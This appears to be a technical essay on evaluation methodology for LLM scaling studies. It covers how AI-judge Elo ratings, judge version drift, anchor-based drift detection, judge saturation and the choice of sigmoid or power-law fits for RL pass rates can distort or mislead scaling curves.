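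A tournament averages over the inconsistencies but doesn't remove them. After fitting the ratings, a team can compare the predicted win rate for each pair of models with the observed one. If the differences are small and unrelated to scale, the ratings are a fair summary. If large models consistently do better against some baselines than their ratings predict, the slope of the scaling curve will depend on which baselines the team included.

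### Right order, wrong distances

A judge can rank models well but still misestimate the gaps between their ratings. Kargi and Salinas had eight open-weight judges compare 55 models on prompts from Chatbot Arena, and checked the resulting Elo ratings against ratings from human votes. The rank correlations were high, from 0.87 to 0.98, but the ratings were off by an average of 28 to 63 points, depending on the judge. The judges' ratings were too low for weak models and too high for strong ones, which exaggerated the differences between them.

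The researchers attribute this to rounding. Their judges scored each response from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the usual procedure reduces the difference to a win, a loss or a tie, so a 9–8 win counts as much as an 8–2 win. They instead converted each score difference s into a win probability, σ(k·s), choosing k to match human votes on other models, and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these probabilities. The average error across the eight judges fell from 45.9 points to 17.9, and the rankings hardly changed.

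If the stretch is uniform, it makes a scaling curve steeper without changing its shape. But it causes errors when a team uses the result to predict users' preferences. If the judge's scale is stretched by 30%, a 300-point lead implies that people will prefer the better model 85% of the time, when the true figure would be 79%.

Ratings can also look more certain than the judgments behind them. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. Judges scored responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Linear and polynomial models fitted to the five scores left 26% of the overall verdict unexplained when GPT-4o mini was the judge, and about 90% when the judge was DeepSeek-R1-32B answering without reasoning first. After the conversion to Elo-style ratings,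 the unexplained share was 0%.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Part of the change is probably ordinary averaging, since a rating pools hundreds of verdicts and unsystematic differences cancel out. A consistent preference for something outside the rubric would not cancel out. A near-perfect fit to the ratings can't rule out such a preference, because the judges' scores on most of the five criteria were strongly correlated (above 0.93). Nor can the usual error bars, which only show how much a rating would vary with a different sample of the same judge's verdicts. Arena-Hard's procedure also gives a strong preference three times the weight of a weak one, so its ratings are not the log-odds of a plain win rate. A team that publishes Elo ratings should keep the individual verdicts and state how it weighted them.

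### Close checkpoints and long responses

Benchmark developers usually defend an AI judge by showing that it ranks well-known models much as people do. Those models tend to differ widely, whereas a scaling study compares neighboring checkpoints or variants of one recipe. *The Progress Illusion* reports a Kendall's τ of 0.87 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena over all pairs of models. For pairs within 2 AlpacaEval points of each other, about the size of the improvements recent papers report, τ falls to 0.20. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about 93% of all pairs but only 60% of the close ones.

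| Pairs of models compared | Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.87 |
| Within 10 points | 0.73 |
| Within 5 points | 0.52 |
| Within 2 points | 0.20 |

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because close pairs are hard for any measure to rank and the human ranking has errors of its own. But the fall still limits what a fitted curve can show. A rise of 20 points over a whole study is reasonable evidence of improvement, but differences of 1 or 2 points between neighboring checkpoints are not reasonable evidence of a bend in the curve. Using more than one reference may help. On WildBench, τ for pairs within 2 points was zero or negative with each of the three references alone, and 0.46 when the scores against all three were averaged. Averaging took three times as many comparisons, though, and spreading a fixed number of AlpacaEval comparisons over several references gave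 no consistent gain.

AI judges tend to favor longer responses, and DPO tends to make responses longer as training continues, so a win rate can rise just because responses get longer. A length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference partly from the difference in length. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction when that difference is set to zero. In the experiments of Xu, Ruis and colleagues, this correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0%, a much larger gain than from the round-robin tournament. However, they used a version of the human ranking that already adjusts for style, which favors length control. The correction can also remove real improvements that take more words to express. Length doesn't fully explain overoptimization either, since the win rate still rose and fell when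 Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO training. It is safest to plot the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length together.

### Separate arenas, peaks and last checkpoints

Raychev and colleagues made many of these choices in one study. They trained Qwen3 models to write short stories using online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new pairs of responses and a judge picks the better one in each pair. The judges were generative reward models, which are language models that give their verdicts as text. "Answer-Only" judges gave just the verdict, while "Thinking" judges reasoned first. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the story-writing models every ten training steps.

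The researchers fitted Elo ratings separately for each judge and each set of competitors, which they call an arena, so a rating of 1,500 from one judge can't be compared with a rating of 1,500 from another. In one run with a trained Thinking judge, the rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. It is informative that the ratings moved in opposite directions, but the gap between them is not meaningful because each arena has its own zero point.

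Even the gold judge's Elo ratings depend on which runs are competing. The story writer trained by a 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge peaked at 961 in an arena of four runs and at 1,488 in an arena that included all the main configurations. Its lead over the writer trained by the matching Thinking judge was much more stable, at 158 points in the small arena and 135 in the large one. A paper that reports an Elo scaling curve should therefore list the competitors, and a team that adds new runs should refit all the ratings together.

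The choice of checkpoint can reverse a result. One experiment compared the trained Thinking judge with an off-the-shelf version of the same model by using each to train a 4-billion-parameter story writer.

| Checkpoint reported | Writer with the trained judge | Writer with the off-the-shelf judge | Implied win rate for the trained judge's writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run's peak | 803 | 542 | 82% |
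| Step 450 | 577 | 414 | 72% |
| Step 460 | 501 | 542 | 44% |

Someone who reports peaks would conclude that training the judge helped a great deal, but someone who reports a single step would conclude that it helped at step 450 and did slight harm at step 460. Changes of 76 and 128 points within ten steps also suggest that single checkpoints are noisy, and Raychev and colleagues don't treat the late reversal as statistically significant.

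Peak ratings are also biased upward, because the highest of many noisy ratings is usually too high. If a run has leveled off and each rating has an independent error of 30 points, the best of 10 checkpoints will overstate the true level by about 46 points on average, and the best of 47, the usual number in this study, by about 67. Longer runs usually have more checkpoints, so a fit to peaks can show improvement with scale when there is none. A team can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and rating it on another. Averaging each run's five best checkpoints, as the study also did, reduces the noise but still favors checkpoints whose ratings are too high.

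Ratings at the last checkpoint, unlike peak ratings, show what happens when someone trains without knowing when to stop. In eight matched comparisons, writers trained by Answer-Only judges had the higher peak seven times, with an average lead of 126 points. They then lost an average of 60 points by the end of training, while writers trained by Thinking judges lost 130. Comparing last checkpoints would therefore widen the average lead to roughly 200 points.

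The choice of checkpoint also affects the slope of a scaling fit. Under Thinking judges, the largest of the four writers, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak around step 130 and then declined, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. A fit to last checkpoints would therefore show less benefit from size than a fit to peaks. Raychev and colleagues fitted the average of each run's five best ratings against the logarithms of the writer's size and the judge's size. With Answer-Only judges, doubling the writer's size was associated with a gain of 176 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons with the smaller writer. Doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points. The fit explained 95% of the variation, but it used six coefficients for 16 configurations, and the researchers present it as a description of their runs, not a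 law.

A different AI judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, also compared 80 pairs of stories from peak checkpoints. The gold ratings imply that the Answer-Only side should win about 69% of comparisons in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% in the one with 14-billion-parameter judges. It won 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%), and both predictions lie above the 95% confidence intervals. The new judge used different instructions and saw each pair only once, so the test doesn't show which judge is right, but it suggests that a lead in Elo points may not carry over from one judge to another.

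Any judge that sees one pair at a time can miss some changes in quality. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only side's peak checkpoint began with the same line. A reader of several stories would notice the repetition, but neither a verdict on a single pair nor a rating built from such verdicts can reflect it.

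## Keeping the judge the same across a scaling study

Judge drift is a change in scores caused by a change in the judge or its prompt rather than in the responses. Scaling studies are especially vulnerable to it because teams usually train small models first and large ones months later, so a change in the judge tends to coincide with an increase in scale. Freezing the judge prevents drift, but a judge that was good enough for the small models may be unable to tell the large ones apart.

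### How drift gets into a fit

Sometimes the judge changes without the team deciding to change it. Many judges are commercial models on a provider's servers, and Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, point out that providers can update or retire them without notice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges within five weeks and warn that their results are a snapshot of that period.

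In other cases the team edits the judge's prompt. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, describes eight stored outputs whose average score was 0 out of 10 under one version of the judge, 8 under the next and 10 under the third. The first version recorded a structural failure in all eight outputs, and the later versions recorded none. Eight outputs are too few to estimate the typical effect of a prompt edit, but they show that the effect can be large.

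The software around the judge can also affect the results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when pairs of judges debated before giving a final verdict. But their program recorded a vote for response A whenever it couldn't parse a first-round verdict. They had not saved the raw outputs, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from this rule.

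In an invented example of how changing judges affects a fit, a model's average score rises by 0.4 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The team changes judges after the fourth of six scales, and the new judge's scores differ from the old judge's by a constant 0.4 points.

| Scale | Old judge throughout | More lenient judge from scale 5 | Stricter judge from scale 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
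| 2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |

A quadratic in log compute fits both of the mixed columns well, with an R² of 0.99 for the lenient judge and 0.98 for the strict one. With the lenient judge, the curve bends upward and predicts a score of 8.8 at scale 8, where the old judge would give 7.8 and the lenient judge 8.2. With the strict judge, the curve flattens and peaks at 6.8 just before scale 9, although the model is still improving at the same rate. It is impossible to tell from the six scores alone whether the judge changed or the model's improvement really sped up or slowed down. Rescoring any of the first four checkpoints with the new judge would reveal the difference.

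### What happened in three version changes

A team might adjust its scores on the assumption that newer judges are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this assumption on 348 research proposals adapted from machine-learning conference submissions. Old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same proposals with the same prompt. The researchers used 48 proposals as anchors, a reference set that included some with known flaws and some without. Their main estimates come from the rest, which they call the pool.

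| Version change | Average shift on the pool, in standard deviations | Kendall's τ between old and new rankings | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

The Qwen shift is roughly half a point on the judge's scale, slightly more than in the invented example. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors, but the result on the pool was smaller, so even the direction of the shift is uncertain. In two later tests on commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model. Five comparisons are too few to establish what is typical, but they show that newer judges are not always stricter.

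For Mistral, the average shift doesn't matter, because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. Only the final score had become uninformative. The model still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same version didn't have this problem when it scored code reviews. A judge that works with one prompt and one kind of task therefore needs to be checked again when either changes.

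The judges sampled their outputs with some randomness, so scoring the proposals twice with the same version also changed which ones made the top 30%. After subtracting this noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 12 percentage points of the turnover to the version change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The 59% figure for Mistral therefore mostly reflects sampling noise.

A larger or newer judge isn't reliably more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on four datasets with human or expert labels. Of 18 steps from one model to the next, only two produced a statistically robust gain. Both were the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, from 46% to 62%. On another dataset, PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter model was no better than the 1.7-billion one. So when scores change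 after a change of judge, you can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the cause is better judgment, a different bias or a difference in how the software read the verdicts. The researchers call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity".

### Which changes recalibration can repair

If a study already has scores from two judges, it is tempting to convert the old scores to the new scale with a formula. Whether that works depends on what changed. Zhang and Yang model a judge's score for a response x as

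s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the response on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w gives their weights, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and the researchers name a type of failure for each.

| Failure | What changes | What the scores show | Can a formula repair it? | Recommended action |
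|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The offset b | All scores move, but the order stays the same | Yes | Calibrate |
| Order | The weights w | Some responses swap places | No | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | The function g becomes nearly flat | Most responses get the same score | No | Don't use the new judge |

If the new judge ranks responses differently from the old one, a formula can't convert old scores to new ones, because two responses with the same old score may need different new scores, and the formula gives both the same one. If the new judge distinguishes responses less finely, its scores vary too little to calibrate against.

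Zhang and Yang class the Qwen change as mainly a shift in the scale's zero point. A linear conversion fitted to 40 or more randomly chosen pool proposals typically removed about three quarters or more of the average gap between versions, but it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. Qwen's rankings also changed more between versions than when one version scored the proposals twice, so the version change affected the order too. Changes in order matter less for a scaling fit than for choosing the best proposals, because each point on the curve is an average over many responses.

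The Gemma change would be a serious problem for a scaling fit. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers scored lowest, but 0.43 more lenient on the third they scored highest. If it treated models' responses the same way, it would lower the scores of small models and raise those of large ones, making the scaling curve steeper. Subtracting the average shift would not remove this error.

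Win rates are less sensitive to a uniform shift in the judge's scores, because a judge that becomes more lenient toward every response also raises the baseline's score. They don't protect against a change in how the judge weighs different qualities. For example, a judge that starts giving more weight to brevity can change its verdicts wherever the two responses differ in length.

Giving both versions of the judge the same background facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap, so adding context to the judge's prompt is not a reliable fix. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma both separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old versions did, which is a reason to rescore the old responses with the new judge.

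### Using anchors to find out whether the judge changed

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, addresses a similar problem in commercial products. When a judge's scores for a product start to fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have changed. Li's method distinguishes the two with a fixed set of responses that people have already scored:

1. Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside the anchors and their human scores and never changes either.
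2. The original judge scores every anchor. The average gap between its scores and the human scores becomes the baseline.
3. During monitoring, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth item.
4. A statistical test checks whether the gap has moved away from the baseline, while a separate test checks whether the product's scores have fallen.
5. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test, or within a set number of items after it (the guard window), the method blames the judge. If only the product test raises an alarm, or the anchor alarm comes too late, it blames the product.

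The method works because the anchors' text and human scores are fixed. A change in the product can't affect them, so only a change in the judge can change the gap.

The test must stay valid however often the team checks it. Li starts a running product at 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by 1 + λ(q − g), where g is the new gap rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, q is the baseline, and λ is a stake chosen from earlier gaps only. A second product with the sign reversed tests for movement in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and the probability that the product ever reaches a threshold c is at most 1/c. Five scoring criteria and two directions give ten products, so a threshold of 100 for each keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

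Li tested the method on rated chatbot responses by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The switch changed average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth item, the method detected the switch in 60 of 60 runs, after a median of about 100 anchor judgments. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth item, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the method detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs with the larger anchor set.

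The new judge was more lenient, so it could not have set off the product alarm, which responds only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on the chatbot responses and 0.23 on the summaries, enough to make a healthy product look worse. With a guard window of 300 items, Li's method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot responses and in every run on the summaries.

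For comparison, Li ran a standard z-test on the same anchors after every new score, with a 5% error rate each time. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the z-test gave at least one on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method. On the summaries, the z-test's false alarm rate was 67%.

A scaling study can use a simpler version because it scores responses in only a few batches. The team can rescore the whole anchor set with each batch and compare the results with the original judge's scores for the same anchors. If individual scores typically change by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average change over 200 anchors has a standard error of about 0.014, small enough to reveal a shift of 0.05. The human scores cancel out of this comparison, so a team can detect drift without them, but it needs them to find out which version of the judge is closer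 to human judgment.

Anchors can miss a change in the judge that affects only some responses. Li pools all topics, which makes the test less sensitive to a change in how the judge scores one topic, such as code. In a scaling study, anchors from small models could miss a change in how the judge scores strong responses, so the set should include responses from the whole range of scales. The human scores can also become outdated if people's standards change.

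The shift measured on the anchors is not a reliable correction for the rest of the study. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the pool, while Gemma's shift was larger on the anchors than on the pool. A team can learn from an anchor check that it needs to rescore, but it can't use the check in place of rescoring.

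### When a frozen judge reaches its limit

Even a fixed judge can distort the scaling curve if it becomes less accurate as responses improve. Suppose three successively larger models truly beat a baseline 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and the judge picks the better response in 90%, 75% and 65% of those comparisons. If its errors don't favor either side, the observed win rates are 58%, 60% and 59%, so the curve is nearly flat even though the models improved.

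Judges differ much more on hard comparisons than on ordinary ones. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on 83% of pairs in MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85%. On JudgeBench, where the pairs are difficult and one response is objectively better, GPT-4o scored 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%. A team that validated GPT-4o on ordinary conversations would have had little warning that it does so much worse on hard pairs. Dietz and colleagues similarly argue that a judge that ranks older search systems correctly may still fail to recognize the next advance.

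Judges trained for the task have the same weakness. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on responses from weaker models and tested them on responses from stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the stronger models solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model. In every setting on these problems, the judges were less accurate on the stronger models' responses. Training on the stronger models' responses instead improved accuracy on those responses by up to 7.6 percentage points.

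The retrained judges were about as accurate as the original judges on the weaker models' responses, which supports rescoring an entire study with an updated judge. In most settings, though, they were less accurate on weak responses than on strong ones, so updating the judge may move some of the distortion to the lower end of the curve.

The problem is worst when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using one model's answers as the key therefore credited weaker models for sharing its mistakes and penalized stronger models for answering correctly where it was wrong.

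This can even make the curve turn downward. In a hypothetical example, a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, and each model in a series gets right everything the previous model did. The judge fits into the same order, so it gets right everything the weaker models do, and the stronger models get right everything it does. When the judge and a model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

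| True accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62% |
| 65% | 77% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the larger models were overoptimized. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking reverses completely when there are only two possible answers and every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fully meet that second condition. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B to rank ten leading models, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. Judges that read and compare responses may do better than these examples suggest, since recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one.

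High average agreement with people doesn't rule out these errors. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge's scores match the true ones on a share r of responses, its estimate of a model's average score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, a judge with 85% agreement could therefore misrank two models whose true scores differ by almost 30 percentage points.

A team can use some human labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. But Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a majority vote over five samples raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3%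 to 48.2%.

The team can check whether the judge has reached its limit by measuring its accuracy separately at each scale. On tasks with checkable answers, the team can pair a correct and an incorrect response from the same checkpoint, as Singh and colleagues did, and count how often the judge picks the correct one. For open-ended writing, it needs human preferences on a sample of pairs from each scale. If the judge's accuracy falls where the curve flattens, the flattening is not good evidence that the models' improvement is slowing.

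### Scoring the whole study with one judge

The safest choice is a judge whose weights the team can download and keep. If only a commercial model is good enough, the team should request a dated version, although the provider may still change how it runs. The team should also use the same prompt, sampling settings, response order, and rules for ties and unreadable verdicts throughout the study.

If the team stores every response, including the baseline's, it can rescore the study later without running the models again. Storing the judge's raw outputs also lets the team check whether a change in scores came from the judge or from the software that parsed its verdicts. Scores collected during training are useful for monitoring, but the scores in the final fit should come from one pass over all the checkpoints at the end, in random order. If the judge changes during that pass, the change will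 mostly add noise instead of correlating with scale.

After any change to the judge or its prompt, the team should rescore the whole study, including the smallest models. This is usually cheap compared with training. Sixty checkpoints with 500 prompts each, judged in both response orders, require 60,000 judgments. At about 0.16 cents for a short verdict, the price in Li's experiments, these would cost roughly $94. A judge that reasons at length would cost more.

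Scores from different versions of the judge should never go into the same fit. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* also recommends this rule. If the old responses are lost and the old judge is unavailable, the team can present two separate curves, but it can't use the step between them as evidence of faster or slower progress.

The published results should include an anchor check from the beginning and end of scoring, with the average shift, the share of responses given the most common score, and the rank correlation between the two rounds, alongside the correlation when the same judge scores the anchors twice. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 judge calls on a varied set of anchors are enough to identify the type of change, although they chose their thresholds after seeing much of their data. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026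 position paper, asks the conference to require something similar from papers whose main claims rely on commercial models: a small set of test prompts, a machine-readable record of the versions used, and a script that anyone can rerun to see whether the model's behavior has changed.

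## Fitting benchmark accuracy: sigmoid, power law or straight line

When a program can check the answers, a team can fit the pass rate directly, without a judge. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so the fitted curve must either level off or be trusted only over a limited range. Researchers mostly use a sigmoid, a power law that approaches a ceiling, or a straight line in the logarithm of compute. These forms often fit the same data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

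### The ScaleRL sigmoid

The most detailed evidence on this choice comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They combined the settings that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. If R₀ is the pass rate on their held-out prompts at the start and R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, their curve is

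R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

A is the asymptote, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If q is the share of the total gain made so far, the equation becomes q/(1 − q) = (C/C_mid)^B. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain therefore takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times when B is 1 and 13 times when B is 1.7.

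The fit to the 100,000-GPU-hour run gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. The table below uses these values and assumes a starting pass rate of 30%. Its last column shows a power-law approximation, explained in the next subsection.

| GPU-hours | Share of total gain | Pass rate, sigmoid | Pass rate, power-law approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 37.2% | below zero |
| 10,909 | 50% | 47.3% | 30.0% |
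| 25,000 | 80% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.1% | 61.9% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.7% | 63.7% |

Fitted curves can change which recipe a team chooses. The run in the table used a batch size of 2,048. With the standard batch size of 768, the fitted values were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. From the same assumed start, the smaller batch would lead by 59% to 46% after 10,000 GPU-hours, and the larger batch would overtake it only at about 38,000. A team that compared the two at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch, which has the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues saw this kind of crossing in their runs and recommend looking for a higher ceiling first and efficiency second. They add in their conference slides that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

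### Why the power law overshot

Pretraining fits usually use a power law. For a pass rate, it takes the form R(C) = A − D/C^B, which has a ceiling A, as the sigmoid does. Khatri and colleagues fitted both the sigmoid and the power law to the early part of their longest run, whose pass rate later leveled off near 0.65.

| Range used for fitting (GPU-hours) | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the sigmoid |
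|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The power law found the right ceiling only when the researchers restricted the fit to high compute, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. In that region the two forms are nearly the same. When C is much larger than C_mid, the term (C_mid/C)^B is small, and 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x for small x. The sigmoid then becomes

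R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B = A − D/C^B, where D = (A − R₀)·C_mid^B

In the first table, this approximation is within 0.2 percentage points of the sigmoid at 50,000 GPU-hours, but it is 17 points too low at the midpoint and negative at 5,000 GPU-hours.

The shapes of the two curves explain the overshoot. Plotted against log compute, a sigmoid bends upward before its midpoint and downward after it, while a power law with a ceiling bends downward everywhere. The run's midpoint was near 11,000 GPU-hours, so a fit that started at 1,500 included many points from the upward bend. These points pull the power law toward a nearly straight line, which requires a small exponent and a distant ceiling. The ceiling in the first fit had probably reached its upper limit, since no pass rate can exceed 1.0. Starting at 5,000 GPU-hours removed some of the points from the upward bend and lowered the ceiling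 to 0.74.

A team could drop all the early points and fit a power law to the rest, but RL runs have few points to spare. Even the longest run had only about 75 evaluations in its fitting range. By the time the power law is accurate, the team has already used most of the run's compute.

This comparison comes from a single run, though other studies suggest something similar. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares a power law with a different saturating curve, L = L_max·(1 − exp(−(C/C₀)^k)), on a measure of how far ahead small language models can reason. The two fits differed most in quality on the three runs nearest their estimated ceilings, and only slightly on a fourth. The choice of form is therefore hard to test until a run begins to level off. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026)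 keep the power law but change the metric, fitting a power law with a floor to the negative logarithm of the success rate.

### What the fitting procedure leaves uncertain

Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit A, B and C_mid together, so they tried every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They fitted B for each combination and kept the one with the smallest squared error. This grid can't return a ceiling above 0.80. The limit made no difference here because the fitted ceiling, 0.645, is well below it, but a team with easier problems would need to extend the grid.

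They also dropped the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training prompts, because the pass rate rises quickly there before settling into the sigmoid. This hardly changed the fitted ceiling for the longest run. Fits that started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours and ended at 50,000 all gave 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. Early points can be more misleading when a recipe is unstable and plateaus prematurely.

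*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the same kind of sigmoid and also drops the earliest data. Removing the last 30% of the run lowered the fitted asymptote by only 1.6%, and removing half of the points at random made it vary by about 1.1%. Random deletion is the weaker check on a forecast because it leaves points near the end of the curve.

To estimate an error margin, Khatri and colleagues trained three independent runs with the same recipe. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences within 0.02 as ties. Generating 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 changed the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.595, a difference within the margin, while allowing longer responses raised it to 0.645. Three runs of one stable recipe are weak evidence for a margin, and the margin doesn't include the error from choosing the wrong curve. Khatri and colleagues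 give no general margin for B, because its uncertainty depends on A. When two recipes have tied ceilings, they refit both curves using the average ceiling and compare the new values of B.

The successful forecasts are also less demanding than they look, because most of the gain came within the fitting range. According to its fitted curve, the longest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, where the fitting range ended. The figure was 90% both for a larger model called Scout, fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000, and for the standard 8-billion-parameter runs, fitted up to 8,000 and extended to 16,000. With the assumed 30% start, the sigmoid predicts that the longest run will gain another 1.6 percentage points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, while a straight line with the sigmoid's slope at 50,000 predicts 2.6. These tests show that stable runs kept leveling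 off as the curve predicted, but not that a team can find the ceiling from the first third of the gain.

If a recipe is unstable, the fitted ceiling may be a level that the run would never reach. The run that used a recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. When a sigmoid doesn't fit such a run, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the best observed score as the ceiling. That score isn't comparable with a fitted asymptote, which extrapolates beyond the data, because it depends on where the run stopped and is partly luck. A table that contains both should label them.

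### The straight line as a piece of the sigmoid

The straight line in log compute is what remains of the sigmoid over a short range. With natural logarithms, the slope of the sigmoid against log C is

dR/d(log C) = (A − R₀)·B·q(1 − q)

where q is again the share of the gain made so far. Near a reference point C_ref, the curve is therefore approximately

R(C) ≈ R(C_ref) + s·log(C/C_ref)

where s is the slope at C_ref. The slope is greatest at the midpoint, where q = 0.5 and s = (A − R₀)·B/4. The sigmoid's curvature is proportional to 1 − 2q, which is zero at the midpoint, so the line is most accurate there.

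A line has only a height and a slope, while the sigmoid has three unknowns even when R₀ is known. So for almost any ceiling above the current pass rate, some values of B and C_mid give the same height and slope. Only the curvature can distinguish these sigmoids, and a short run shows little of it.

The next table compares the earlier worked curve with a second sigmoid that has a ceiling of 0.80, a B of 1.30 and a midpoint of 17,900 GPU-hours. It also includes the straight line that touches both curves at 10,909 GPU-hours.

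| GPU-hours | Sigmoid with ceiling 0.645 | Sigmoid with ceiling 0.80 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 37.2% | 38.0% | 35.8% |
| 7,500 | 41.9% | 42.2% | 41.8% |
| 10,909 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| 15,000 | 51.8% | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| 100,000 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 79.7% |

Between 5,000 and 15,000 GPU-hours, the two sigmoids never differ by more than 0.8 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts and 16 attempts at each, random sampling of responses alone can give a checkpoint's accuracy a standard error of up to 0.4 points, and training adds more noise. Yet at 100,000 GPU-hours the two forecasts are 11 points apart. The straight line passes 100% at about 400,000 GPU-hours, so it can't hold indefinitely.

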